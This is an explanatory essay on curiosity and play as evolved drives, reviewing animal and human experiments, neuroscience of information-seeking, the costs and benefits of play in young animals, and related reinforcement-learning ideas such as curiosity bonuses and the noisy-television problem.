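# Curiosity and play as evolved drives, and the abilities they produced beyond what survival required

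## What curiosity and play are, and the claim made about them

Some people spend years on chess or on number theory, the study of whole numbers. The human brain evolved among hunter-gatherers who needed neither, so natural selection had no obvious way to favour skill at them. One common explanation is that these pursuits grow out of curiosity and play. Many animals explore, handle strange objects and play without getting food or safety in return, and many biologists suspect that these habits once brought enough knowledge and skill to be worth the effort. On this account, the number theorist follows the same drive well past the point at which it helped anyone survive.

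### Terms from biology and psychology

Fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. A woman who has no children but helps raise her nieces adds to her fitness, because they carry many of her genes. An innate drive is an inborn tendency to find certain things rewarding, such as food, warmth or new information. For example, babies like sweet tastes before anyone teaches them to.

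Curiosity is the drive to seek information for its own sake. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reader who loses sleep to finish a novel, then goes straight back to the bookshop for another. She would not buy the same book again, because she knows how it ends.

Researchers define curiosity differently. Ady and colleagues treat it as an umbrella term, and separate the wish for one particular answer ("specific" curiosity) from the wish for any stimulation when bored ("diversive" curiosity). *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* uses a broad definition, any drive to gain information, which includes an ape's search for hidden food. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, separate instrumental information, which improves a decision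 the animal faces now, from non-instrumental information, which does not. Only curiosity about non-instrumental information raises the puzzle about number theory, because the need for food explains why an ape searches for it.

Play is voluntary, repeated activity that resembles useful behaviour but does not serve its usual purpose at the time, done when the animal is relaxed and safe. A kitten stalking a ball of wool, for example, goes through some of the motions of hunting but catches no food. This definition condenses five criteria from the animal behaviour researcher Gordon Burghardt, listed in *Nature play in early childhood education*: the behaviour does not fully serve its usual purpose; the animal does it spontaneously and for pleasure; it is incomplete or awkward compared with the serious version, or appears earlier in life; the animal repeats it without falling into a fixed routine;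 and it starts when the animal is well fed, warm and safe. The fourth criterion excludes a caged bear's pacing, which is repetitive and useless but follows a fixed routine.

Intrinsic motivation means doing something because the activity itself is rewarding, rather than for a separate result. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, compare a pupil who does mathematics homework out of interest with a classmate who does it for the grade. A child who does the homework because it may lead to a job is still extrinsically motivated, even if nobody is pushing them, because the job is a separate result. In related philosophical terms, the interested pupil values the mathematics terminally, or for itself, while the classmate values it instrumentally, or only as a means to the grade.

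### Terms from machine learning

Computer scientists who have tried to build curiosity into software use a more exact vocabulary. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial which actions bring the most reward. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) explains the standard set-up for non-specialists. A learner, called an agent, receives a number at each moment, the reward signal, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total it can expect. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total has the form r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward the agent receives in each situation. A chess program might receive 1 for a won game and 0 for everything else, so it plays dozens of moves before it receives any sign of whether they were good.

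A curiosity bonus is extra reward for meeting something new, surprising or informative. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes a simple version that counts an agent's visits to each situation and gives a reward inversely proportional to the count, so the tenth visit brings a tenth of the reward of the first. Designers commonly combine the bonus (intrinsic reward) with the reward for the task (extrinsic reward) in a weighted sum, r = α·r(intrinsic) + β·r(extrinsic). If β is zero, the bonus is the agent's only reward.

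Prediction error is the gap between what a learner expected to observe and what it observed, as when someone lifts a carton that looks full and finds it empty. Learning progress is the rate at which that error falls. Oudeyer and colleagues illustrate the difference with an infant who could attend to a wall, to her own moving hand, or to the colour of the next car that passes the window. She predicts the wall perfectly from the start and never gets better at predicting the cars, but her predictions about her hand start out poor and improve. A learner that seeks progress will therefore watch the hand, while one that seeks only error will end up watching the cars. The cars are a mild case of what researchers call a noisy television, which is any source of endless, unpredictable and useless change that holds the attention of an agent rewarded for surprise or novelty.

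Barto starts from the idea that learning works the same way for every kind of reward. If brains resemble reinforcement learning agents in this respect, treating new information as a reward is enough to make an animal curious, without a second learning system.

### Selection sets the drives, and learning builds the skills

Selection and learning both shape behaviour. Over generations, selection changes what animals find rewarding. Through within-lifetime learning, a brain or agent then uses its own experience to find out how to get those rewards. A rat inherits a liking for sugar but has to learn that there is sugar in the bin behind the bakery. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe this in terms of primary rewards, which evolution has wired in, and secondary rewards, which an animal comes to like because they have predicted a primary reward.

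Curiosity could in principle belong to either group, but Singh and colleagues conclude that it is built in. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger and pain, or from things the animal has learned to associate with relieving them. On that theory, a baby explores because exploring has led to milk. Singh and colleagues give two reasons why most psychologists abandoned this explanation of curiosity. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had time to learn such an association. And a secondary reward stops motivating an animal unless it continues to be paired with the primary one, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating without that pairing. Harry Harlow's monkeys, which worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without food rewards, are part of the same body of evidence. The conclusion seems right, though it leaves open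 whether evolution built in one general appetite for information or several narrower ones.

The two levels also have different measures of success. Fitness depends on an animal's whole life and on its descendants, but its brain can learn only from the rewards it receives during its own life. So a drive can be useful even if the animal neither knows what the use is nor wants it. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James defined instinct as acting so as to produce certain ends "without foresight of the ends". His example was a bird that presses oil from a gland and spreads it on her feathers. Similarly, a toddler who drops a spoon from a high chair twenty times is learning something about falling objects, whether or not she is interested in the subject. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1992) describes organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than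 as fitness-maximizers", meaning that they carry out the behaviour that selection favoured in their ancestors and do not calculate what would leave the most descendants today.

### The claim in four steps

The argument from foraging to number theory goes as follows.

1. Exploration and practice pay off late and unpredictably.
2. Selection therefore made them rewarding in themselves.
3. The reward does not stop when the use stops.
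4. So ability runs past need.

People who study risks from AI care about this argument because developers use rewards to shape AI systems. If human abilities and wants went beyond what selection favoured, a trained system's abilities and wants might go beyond what its developers intended. They also want to know whether a capable system needs a reward for curiosity at all, and whether a curious system would be safe.

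Each step could be false while the others hold, and different evidence bears on each. Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, addresses the late and uncertain rewards of exploring by comparing animals with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned from wins alone and had no curiosity. AlphaZero had the whole board in view, and a chess game averages about 40 moves a side. An animal sees only part of its surroundings, and signals of food or danger are rare among the many others it receives. An animal that explored only when exploring had recently been rewarded would therefore learn very little.

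A link between exploring or playing when young and doing better much later would support this step in real animals. Careful studies that found no such link, or found that the benefit was immediate, would count against it. The evidence on play is mixed. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) cites some field studies that found benefits and others that found none. It also presents a mathematical model of a young mammal that can forage, play or rest, and identifies conditions in which the animal should play even though foraging is better practice and also provides food. The model shows that play could benefit animals through practice, but fieldwork is needed to establish whether it does in a given species.

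If exploration went from being useful to being rewarding in itself, animals should explore early in life and give things up to do it. Nagel recounts a 1925 experiment in which rats that had gone 24 hours without food explored their fresh bedding before turning to the food in their cages. The early exploration that was evidence against Hull also supports this prediction. The claim that selection made exploration rewarding because it was useful is harder to test. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context*, a study of wild orangutans, gives the usual reasoning that play probably has a benefit because it is so widespread in animals despite its considerable disadvantages. Mallpress and Špinka mention a rival possibility, a theoretical model in which play spreads with no direct benefit to the player, because the energy that players burn is no longer available to their competitors.

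The easiest part of the claim to test is whether curiosity stays rewarding when it has no use, because an experimenter can offer an animal information it can't use. Ajuwon and colleagues review experiments in which an animal picks one of two options, waits perhaps ten seconds, and then gets food or nothing. One option immediately signals whether food is coming, while the other gives no advance information. The signal can't change the outcome, yet pigeons and starlings choose the option that provides it even when that option yields a fifth as much food.

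Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a wild bird that learns no food is coming can leave and look elsewhere. Birds in the laboratory can't do this, yet their preference for the signal persists. If so, the birds show a reward outlasting its use, but they are a poor example of curiosity because the mechanism that persists is one for finding food. Another explanation is that the birds come to like the signal for "food is coming", and pigeons do seem uninterested in signals that carry only bad news. Ajuwon and colleagues propose testing whether animals will also seek information that has nothing to do with food. They find the best evidence for something like human curiosity in rhesus macaques. A drive that faded as its use faded would count against this step in the argument, and there are hints of limits. Rats stop choosing the signal when doing so means losing a lot of food, and goldfish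 showed no preference for it at all.

The final step needs more than persistence, since a moth keeps returning to a lamp without getting better at anything. For ability to grow, the drive has to act on a brain that can learn things its ancestors never met. There is some evidence that curiosity helps with the learning itself. Oudeyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults remembered more of the answers to trivia questions that had made them curious. If the drive is for learning progress, it stops when there is nothing left to learn, but a subject like number theory still has more to learn. High skill in subjects with no ancestral counterpart, among people who pursue them out of interest, would support the step. It would count against the step if pay and prestige explained the effort, or if ancestral life, with its rivalries and alliances, demanded as much intelligence as mathematics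 does.

### Three things "beyond fitness needs" can mean

People who say that human abilities go beyond what fitness required may mean one of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

People who say an ability goes beyond what survival required may mean that it had no use when the brain that supports it evolved. Reading is a clear case, since writing did not exist then. They may instead mean that the ability is a by-product of a trait that selection favoured, as the redness of blood is a by-product of a molecule that carries oxygen. An ability often fits both descriptions, but it need not. If singing began as a by-product of speech, parents may still have used it to calm infants from the start. Or they may mean that the activity now reduces the number of descendants a person has, as when someone puts off having children for a doctorate and ends up with fewer.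 A liking for sugar may do this kind of harm today, although it was useful when it evolved and no one considers it a by-product.

The claim about a present reproductive disadvantage needs the most care, because it is the easiest to measure and provides the least evidence about the past. Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is a historical claim that the trait had an advantage over its alternatives and that this advantage helped to bring it about. The number of children chess players have today can neither establish nor refute such a claim.

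Overshoot is ability or activity beyond what raised fitness when selection favoured the drive behind it. Skill at number theory would count as overshoot if it was no use to foragers, or if it is a by-product of abilities that were useful to them. It would still count if number theorists today had more children than other people.

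## Monkeys that work at puzzles without being fed

An animal might explore because exploring is rewarding in itself, or because exploring has led it to food in the past. These motives are hard to tell apart in the wild, where an animal that explores enough will find food. In a laboratory, an experimenter can offer no food and see whether the animal keeps exploring. Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, did this with rhesus monkeys and mechanical puzzles in 1950, and his colleague Robert Butler did it with a window in 1953.

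### Puzzles, screws and a window

Harlow's puzzle had six catches, clasps and levers, which a monkey had to work in the right order. Solving it brought no food. Nagel recounts that the monkeys kept handling the puzzle until they could solve it with high accuracy, and that Harlow found their learning curve no different from that of hungry or thirsty animals working for food or water. Butler's review of the field, *Stimulation Drives*, reports that monkeys will handle such devices repeatedly throughout a ten-hour session.

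Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer ran a similar experiment in the same year with a simpler puzzle, made of a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys again learned to open it without being fed. When the experimenters then added food, the monkeys made more mistakes. They may have simply grabbed at the hasp because they knew there was food under it. People often cite the result as evidence that rewards spoil curiosity, but it doesn't show that the monkeys cared more about the puzzle than about the food.

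Monkeys can also learn which color to choose when the only reward is handling an object. Butler describes a board fitted with pairs of screw eyes (screws with a ring for a head), one red and one green in each pair. The red ones came out easily and the green ones didn't. A monkey that took hold of a red one could keep it for several seconds. Within a few sessions, the monkeys were reaching for the red ones and mostly leaving the green ones alone. Kittens and raccoons learned simple mazes for the chance to handle rubber balls or crumpled paper.

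In Butler's window experiments, a monkey sat in a dimly lit box and chose between yellow and blue. Choosing the right colour let it look out briefly, and monkeys learned which colour to choose for that reward alone. In other tests, they held open a spring-loaded door for several hours each day, as long as there was something lively to watch. Isolated monkeys also preferred a lever that played 12 seconds of noise from the colony room to one that did nothing, and when the experimenter swapped the levers' functions, the monkeys switched levers.

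Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook caption based on a 1954 paper by Butler and Harlow, reports that a toy train was a strong incentive for a peeking monkey and a bowl of fruit a weaker one. If the view through the window had been a learned stand-in for food, food should have been the best thing to see. A bowl of fruit is duller to look at than a moving train, but that explains the difference only if the monkey cares about what it sees.

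### Why this troubled the theory of bodily needs

Clark Hull's theory traced all motivation to bodily needs and also explained how animals learn. A shortage of food or water makes an animal active. When something it does relieves the shortage, the relief strengthens that behaviour, so the animal is more likely to repeat it the next time it is hungry or thirsty. On this theory, a monkey that is fed, watered and free of pain has little reason to do anything, let alone undo the same catches for ten hours.

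The theory had other problems besides curiosity. Singh and colleagues point out that animals eagerly eat food that does nothing for their bodily needs, and that animals lacking nothing will work for electrical stimulation of the brain. But exploration was harder to explain, because it sometimes competes with those needs. Nagel cites a 1931 study in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty crossed a painfully electrified floor to reach new areas. In *Curiosidad y exploracion* (1970), a Spanish translation of his 1966 article, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne adds the example of birds that risk their lives by approaching strange and possibly dangerous objects. He also disagrees with Freud's idea, which some of Hull's followers shared, that behaviour aims to keep stimulation to a minimum, and remarks that anyone who has had to look after a bored child must have doubted it.

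Berlyne argued that exploration begins too soon after birth to be learned as a way to get food, and monkeys provide some of the best evidence for this. According to Butler, infant rhesus monkeys begin handling objects within the first few days of life. By two or three months, they learn to solve simple problems for the chance to handle something, and they work a lever to see out of their quarters.

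The handling in the first few days is better evidence than the learning at two months, because by two months an infant has fed hundreds of times and could have formed many associations. Even then, it isn't clear what it would have associated with milk. Its mother feeds it whether or not it has been fiddling with a peg, so the fiddling doesn't predict the feeding. Any such association should also fade once the pegs and the milk stop going together, but as the previous section described, it doesn't.

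Human infants also come to prefer more complex patterns as they grow. Berlyne reports that newborns look longer at a chequerboard of two squares by two than at finer ones. At eight weeks they prefer a board of medium complexity, and at 20 weeks they prefer one of 24 squares by 24. Eyesight improves over these months, but an eight-week-old can already tell the finest board from plain grey. The preference appears to depend on how much the infant can take in, and it is difficult to see how infants could have learned it through being fed.

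### Information or mere stimulation

Butler was not convinced that his monkeys were curious. Curiosity implies that an animal wants to learn something, and he thought that a drive for stimulation, and for changes in it, was enough to explain most of the results. An animal with this drive wants something to look at or listen to, and it may learn as a side effect.

He had good evidence for this. Mice, rats and monkeys in dark cages repeatedly press a lever that briefly turns on a light, which tells them very little. Monkeys press more the longer they have been in the dark, up to eight hours. Rats that control the lighting in their cage give themselves nearly the same amount of light every day, much as they might eat a regular amount of food. Given two copies of the same film, monkeys watch one for longer if it is in focus, brighter, in colour, the right way up or at normal speed. Some of these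 qualities make a film more informative, but brightness and colour could simply be pleasant.

The distinction matters for the argument about number theory because a flashing light would satisfy a drive for stimulation as well as a theorem would, and probably better. The drive that leads people to mathematics must therefore be a drive to find things out.

Rats that have just explored one arm of a T-shaped maze tend to choose the other arm next, but this could be because they are tired of the first. To test this, experimenters held rats behind a glass door in the stem of the T, where they could see one black arm and one white arm. They then took the rats out and replaced one arm, so that both were the same colour. The rats had just seen both colours, so neither should have bored them more than the other. Almost every rat went into the arm that had changed. Butler accepts this as evidence that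 animals are drawn to the new rather than driven off by the old, but a drive for change would also explain it.

Berlyne tried to separate curiosity from boredom in people. He showed them a blurred picture and let them press a key to replace it with a sharp one. In preliminary results, people found it more rewarding to see the same picture made clear than to see a different sharp picture. Both provide new stimulation, but only the first shows what the blurred picture was. Berlyne counted only the wish for a particular answer as curiosity, so on his view some of Butler's monkeys, after hours in an empty box, may have been bored rather than curious. That seems plausible for the light-pressing but fits the puzzles less well, because a monkey that only wants something to handle doesn't need to get the order right.

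### What neurons do when information is on offer

Researchers can now ask whether the brain treats information as it treats food and water. Dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire when an animal gets a larger reward than it expected or sees a cue that a reward is coming. In *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009) tested whether the same neurons also respond to cues that information is coming.

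In one experiment, two macaques chose between coloured targets by looking at one of them. Either choice earned a large or a small drink of water, with the same odds. After choosing one target, the monkey saw a symbol that showed which drink was coming, while the symbol that followed the other target meant nothing. The monkeys came to prefer the informative target, although it brought them no extra water. The dopamine neurons that responded to cues for water also responded to cues that information was coming, more strongly when the monkey's preference was stronger.

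*The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice* describes another macaque experiment, which used three targets. An informative symbol followed the first target every time, the second half the time and the third never. The monkeys strongly preferred the first target to the second, and the second to the third, which makes it unlikely that they just liked a particular colour. Ajuwon and colleagues add that monkeys, like people, want information more when they are more uncertain, and prefer to get it early.

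### The objection that information is rewarding only because reward follows

All these symbols were about water, so the monkeys, like the pigeons in the previous section, may just have enjoyed the good news.

The most developed form of this objection is about savouring. If you learn on Monday that you have won a holiday, you get several days of looking forward to it that you would miss if you found out only at the airport. An early cue is therefore worth having even though it doesn't change the prize. *The modulation of savouring* proposes that surprise at good news makes the looking forward more intense, which would explain why getting bad news half the time doesn't cancel out the benefit. With that addition, its mathematical model reproduces both the macaques' choices among the three targets and the activity of neurons in the lateral habenula, a small brain region that sends signals to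 the dopamine neurons.

*The value of what's to come* supports the model with brain imaging of people waiting for rewards. Activity in a region at the front of the brain followed the pleasure of anticipation that the model predicted, separately from the ordinary expectation of reward. The midbrain area that contains dopamine neurons also responded to advance information as the model predicted. So the experiments with water can't settle whether monkeys value information for itself, because savouring explains the results about as well as curiosity does.

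A better reply comes from experiments in which the information isn't about a reward. Monkeys will act to see a new picture even when it has no effect on what they get to drink. In *A primate temporal cortex–zona incerta pathway for novelty seeking*, Takaya Ogasawara and colleagues (2022) showed monkeys familiar objects, some of which led to the appearance of a new one. The monkeys were quicker to look at the objects that led to a new one. Neurons in the zona incerta, a thin strip of tissue deep in the brain, became active when a monkey was about to see something new. When the researchers temporarily silenced the region, the monkeys became less keen on novelty.

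In *A cell type–specific cortico-subcortical brain circuit for investigatory and novelty-seeking behavior* (2021), Mehran Ahmadlou and colleagues had already reported something similar in mice. Switching on a particular group of neurons in the zona incerta made mice investigate new objects and unfamiliar mice for longer and more thoroughly, and suppressing those neurons made them investigate less. Because the researchers changed the neurons' activity rather than only recording it, the results show that the region contributes to the behaviour, not just that the two go together.

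Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, review other ways the brain handles information and reward differently. Nearly all dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond to an unexpected reward, but only some respond to new things or to signs that something new is coming. In the dorsal striatum, another part of the macaque brain, a group of neurons becomes active before information arrives, and their activity depends little on the size of the reward. If information were only a sign of reward, one would expect these neurons to respond more when the reward was bigger.

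This reply is good but incomplete. The monkeys in these experiments had had plenty of time to learn that new things sometimes bring rewards, and a learned interest could in principle come to have its own neurons. Ruling that out also requires the evidence from infancy. Together, the two kinds of evidence make a fairly strong case that selection made the interest innate, at least in rhesus monkeys, because Hull's defenders would have to explain both why it begins within days of birth and why it does not depend on the size of the reward in adulthood.

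### People who risk a shock to find out

People will also accept pain for information. Nagel describes an experiment in which Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left people in a room with a box of trick pens. Ten had a red sticker, which meant the pen would give a mildly painful electric shock when clicked. Ten had a green sticker, which meant no shock, and ten had a yellow sticker, which meant the pen might do either. People clicked more yellow pens than red and green ones together.

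Savouring can't explain this very well, because a yellow pen was at best harmless, so there was no treat to look forward to. Boredom doesn't explain it either, since someone who wanted variety could have alternated between red and green pens and known what to expect. Some may have enjoyed the relief when a yellow pen turned out to be harmless, or the small thrill of a dare, but these also depend on not knowing what the pen would do.

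In *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger...*, Johnny King Lau and colleagues (2020) compared this kind of curiosity with hunger. They showed people either food or a magic trick and offered them a gamble. Those who won could have the food or learn how the trick worked, and those who lost faced an electric shock. People were more willing to gamble when they were more curious about the trick or wanted the food more. Brain scans showed that, for both prizes, accepting the gamble was associated with activity in the striatum, which receives much of the brain's dopamine.

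The behaviour is more informative than the scans. It shows that curiosity about something as useless as a magic trick can outweigh a threat of pain. The scans show that the brain weighs curiosity and hunger in some of the same tissue, but money, which people learn to want, also activates the striatum. The overlap is therefore consistent with curiosity being either a learned reward or an innate one.

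### Captive apes, wild apes, and what holds curiosity down

Wild apes show less interest in new things than one would expect if that interest is innate. In *Contrasting responses to novelty by wild and captive orangutans*, Sofia Forss, Caroline Schuppli and colleagues (2015) found that wild orangutans tended to avoid unfamiliar things, while zoo orangutans approached and explored them much more readily. The usual explanation is that both have the same drive, but danger and the daily work of finding food suppress it in the forest. A strange object there could be a trap or a poisonous fruit, and a young orangutan can learn what is safe by watching its mother. In a zoo, keepers bring the food and there are no predators.

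Good experimental evidence supports the part about danger. Butler reports that rats freeze in a maze where they have had shocks, and that monkeys stop opening the window if the last thing they saw through it was a large dog close up. Infant chimpanzees at first retreat from a strange object to the back of the cage, but they explore more as they meet more new objects without harm. This is what we would expect if fear had been suppressing an interest they already had.

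The part about hunger is much less certain. Butler counted about twenty studies of hungry or thirsty rats and found their results badly inconsistent, partly because many of them did not distinguish exploring from moving about. He concluded that hunger probably increases curiosity, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. In an octopus study that Nagel cites, hungry animals touched clams more than well-fed ones did, but hunger made no difference to how much they explored plastic toys.

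One result with human infants does suggest that hunger interferes with curiosity. Geva, Gardner and Karmel (1999), in *Feeding-Based Arousal Effects on Visual Recognition Memory in Early Infancy*, tested babies before and after a feed. Newborns and one-month-olds preferred a familiar picture before feeding and a new one afterwards. Infants tested only after feeding also preferred the new picture, so the change wasn't due to having looked at the pictures for longer. The researchers attributed it to arousal, assuming that babies are calmer after a feed. If so, an agitated baby that wasn't hungry might also prefer the familiar picture. This isn't enough evidence to conclude that a wild orangutan would explore more if it had more fruit.

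There are also reasons to doubt the comparison between zoo and wild apes, because zoo apes have spent their lives around people and have learned that the things people hand them are usually harmless and sometimes edible. *Captivity and habituation to humans raise curiosity in vervet monkeys* (Forss et al., 2022) reports signs of this in another species, with both captivity and being used to people linked to more curiosity. A wild ape may avoid a plastic toy because it smells of humans.

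Boredom could also explain the difference between the zoo apes and the wild ones. In one of Butler's experiments, monkeys spent two, four or eight hours in an empty lit box before he unlocked the window, and the longer they had waited, the more often they opened it. A zoo enclosure is more interesting than an empty box but much less so than a rainforest. If boredom is the explanation, captivity has made the zoo apes unusually eager for things to do, and the wild apes show the normal level of eagerness.

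Moving apes between the two settings would help to separate these explanations, but it would change their safety, food and contact with people all at once. Varying one at a time would be more useful, for example by comparing wild groups that have equal contact with people but different numbers of predators. Boredom may also have affected Harlow's and Butler's monkeys, which lived in cages, so a wild macaque might well have less patience with a six-part puzzle.

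## What play costs young animals and what it gives them

An innate drive to explore could still be useless. The argument from foraging to number theory starts from the premise that exploration and practice bring benefits late and unpredictably. Harlow's monkeys can't test this, because nobody measured whether the puzzles benefited them later in life. Play is a better test, because biologists can measure how much energy it uses, how much it slows a young animal's growth and how much danger it adds. If selection has preserved play despite these harms, animals that play more should benefit from it.

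### How to recognise play

In *Do bumble bees play?* (2022), Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues applied Burghardt's five criteria to bumblebees that rolled small wooden balls. For three hours a day over 18 days, they let 45 bees from one colony walk from their nest to a feeding area. An open path led straight to the food, with nine loose balls on one side and nine balls stuck to the floor on the other.

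The bees rolled balls 910 times, and one bee did it 117 times. Most rolled balls again on later days, after they had found the food. None extended its tongue at a ball, as a bee looking for nectar would have. They rolled the balls in all directions and often carried on after reaching a wall, whereas bees clearing rubbish would have pushed them away from the path. In 528 contacts, no male showed the mating movements expected if it had mistaken the ball for a female.

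To test whether rolling was rewarding, the researchers gave another 42 bees access to a blue chamber and a yellow one, only one of which contained balls. When the bees later chose between the two empty chambers, they tended to enter the colour where they had found balls. The 910 rolls are more convincing evidence, because the bees in this test also strongly preferred yellow, and chance alone would produce an effect of the balls this large about one time in forty.

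The bees were probably playing, but it is much less clear what they gained from it. Females rolled balls most at about three days old, before they did much foraging, when practice at handling things would be most useful. But the bees never got faster at it, and males, which bring no food to the colony, rolled each ball for longer than females. Galpayage Dona and colleagues take the lack of improvement as a sign that the bees weren't working towards a goal, but it also means there is no sign that they were learning anything.

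### What play costs

Biologists assumed that play had substantial drawbacks until the 1980s, when they began to measure them. Lynda Sharpe, a biologist who studied wild meerkats, gives some of the results in replies to readers of her blog (Sharpe, *So you think you know why animals play* (2011)). Young mammals spend only about 3 to 8 per cent of their time playing. Play uses about 1 per cent of the daily energy of white-tailed deer, 2 per cent for pronghorns and 4 to 9 per cent for cats. Yet pronghorn fawns would have been 7 per cent larger at weaning if they had put that energy into growth.

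Play can also be dangerous. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi report in *Playing on the Edge of the Sea* that Robert Harcourt (1991) counted 102 attacks and 26 kills by South American sea lions on young fur seals, and that 85 per cent of the pups that died were playing in tidal pools at the time. Sharpe adds that the pups spent only 6 per cent of their time playing. Together, these figures would make a minute of play more than 80 times as deadly as a minute of anything else. That exaggerates the effect of play itself, because a pup sitting quietly in the same pool would also have been within reach of a sea lion. Still, avoiding the danger by staying out of the pools would have meant giving up play there.

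The best evidence that play slows growth comes from wild Assamese macaques. In *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015) recorded how much young monkeys ran, climbed and leapt in play, and measured their growth from photographs. After allowing for the food supply, they found that the monkeys that played more grew less. Even when food was only moderately short, differences in play accounted for up to half of the variation in growth. Males played more than females and grew less. Earlier studies of other animals had found that those that played more also grew more, but an animal with plenty of food can do both.

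Human children may face a similar trade-off. *Evidence for energetic tradeoffs between physical activity and childhood growth* finds that more active children tend to grow less, and that the link is weaker where food is plentiful. The result covers all physical activity, and hard labour also stunts children, so it is better evidence about how exertion affects growth than about play.

### Practice in moving and hunting

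One explanation of play is that it trains the body for movements the animal will need. If so, animals that play more should acquire skills sooner or perform them better. Berghänel (2016), in *Immature development in wild Assamese macaques (Macaca assamensis)*, recorded when each of 17 young macaques first managed each of 38 movements. Those that played more managed them earlier, which supports the first prediction.

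Agile monkeys might simply enjoy playing more, so Berghänel also analysed the order of events. The results suggested that play led to skill and not only the reverse. The macaque study is therefore more informative than most, although it is observational and covers only 17 animals. It also does not show whether the less playful monkeys later caught up.

Young Belding's ground squirrels climbed larger and larger experimental boxes over the weeks in which they played, according to *Play behavior and motor development in juvenile Belding's ground squirrels (Spermophilus beldingi)* (2004). They seem to look for harder things to do, as an animal that wanted practice would, but they were also growing, which would have made larger boxes easier to climb.

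In well-known experiments published in 1980, Tim Caro compared kittens that had objects to play with and kittens that did not, and found no clear difference in how well they later dealt with prey. This counts against the assumption that a kitten playing with a ball of wool is learning to hunt. Play could still help with a cat's first few attempts, before it has had much practice on real mice.

Another result from cats supports the practice explanation. In most species, young animals play less when food is short. But *Evidence for litter differences in play behaviour in pre-weaned pigs* cites a study in which kittens played more after researchers used a drug to interrupt their mothers' milk. A kitten that must soon feed itself has more reason to practise. If play only used up spare energy, the kittens should have played less.

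### Learning to fight and get along

Play fighting might teach animals to win real fights, make allies or live peacefully together. Meerkats are a good species in which to test this because they depend on cooperation, and the few that win dominant positions do most of the breeding. Sharpe (2005), in *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, looked for each benefit in a wild population and found none.

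Meerkats that played together were no less aggressive towards each other. Playing more did not make an animal stay in its group longer or do more of the group's work. Young meerkats did not play more with the companions they later left the group with. In a six-year study of 76 animals, those that fought their way to dominance had played no more as pups than the littermates they defeated, and had been no better at it.

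Play used energy that these meerkats couldn't always spare. They played less when they were eating less, and they played more when Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues gave them extra food (*Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats*, 2002). So the failure to find a benefit can't be explained by play being effortless. Sharpe concluded that play was unlikely to serve these social purposes in any mammal, and suggested that it helps the outer layer of the brain to grow.

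Sharpe's conclusion about all mammals goes too far. If a modest amount of play is enough, and every meerkat pup gets that much, then differences above that amount won't predict anything. Researchers would need to compare pups that play with pups that don't. Sharpe explains in Natural History that she couldn't do this because nobody has managed to stop young mammals playing, even in captivity, without disrupting their lives so badly that any later change is impossible to interpret.

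Sergio Pellis, Vivien Pellis and their colleagues have come closest to isolating the effects of play, using laboratory rats. They housed some young rats with other young rats and some with adults, which seldom play, so the second group had company but little play. The rats that had played developed different connections in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps control behaviour. Rats that grow up without play also tend to be worse at adjusting their movements to another rat's. Adult companions differ from young ones in other ways, so play may not explain all of these differences, but the method provides better evidence of what play causes than counting how often wild animals play.

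The findings on rats and meerkats may not contradict each other. A play fight continues only if both animals hold back a little, and the Pellises think this teaches restraint and attention to a partner. An animal could learn those things without getting better at winning fights.

In wild chimpanzees, social play is correlated with several signs of growing up, including first travelling alone and first grooming animals outside the family. *A systematic review of play invitation signals in great apes* cites this as support for the idea that play builds skills. The correlation doesn't establish this, because a healthy, confident chimpanzee might both play more and reach these milestones sooner.

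### Training for the unexpected

Marek Špinka, Ruth Newberry and Marc Bekoff proposed in 2001 that play prepares animals for surprises. Playing animals often put themselves at a disadvantage by spinning, tumbling or letting a weaker partner get on top. On this hypothesis, they are learning to recover physically and emotionally when things go wrong. Animals that play more should therefore cope better in unfamiliar situations, not only in hunts or fights.

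Young animals that practice stalking become better at it, but practice at dealing with the unfamiliar could help with things no ancestor ever met, such as number theory.

The ground squirrels provide some support. In *Play behavior and responses to novel situations in juvenile ground squirrels*, Marks, Vizconde and colleagues (2017) compared young squirrels that played a lot with those that played least. Over a series of tests, the playful squirrels' escape times improved more. The researchers suspect that a minimum amount of play may be enough to bring some of the benefit, which would help explain the meerkat results.

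Their study compared squirrels that chose how much to play, and bold squirrels might both play more and escape faster. In *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024) therefore walked towards young squirrels at play to break up their games, and found that this affected how cautious the squirrels became. This is rare experimental evidence from the wild, but it concerns temperament, and a change in caution could help or harm a squirrel depending on how many predators there are.

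### Play as a use of spare energy

Burghardt's surplus resource theory starts with the conditions that let animals play. A young mammal or bird has parents that feed and guard it, a body that produces plenty of energy, and little it must do. It uses some of that energy for fragments of hunting, fleeing and fighting. In his account, the earliest play may have had no function, and play acquired functions through selection only later, in some species more than others.

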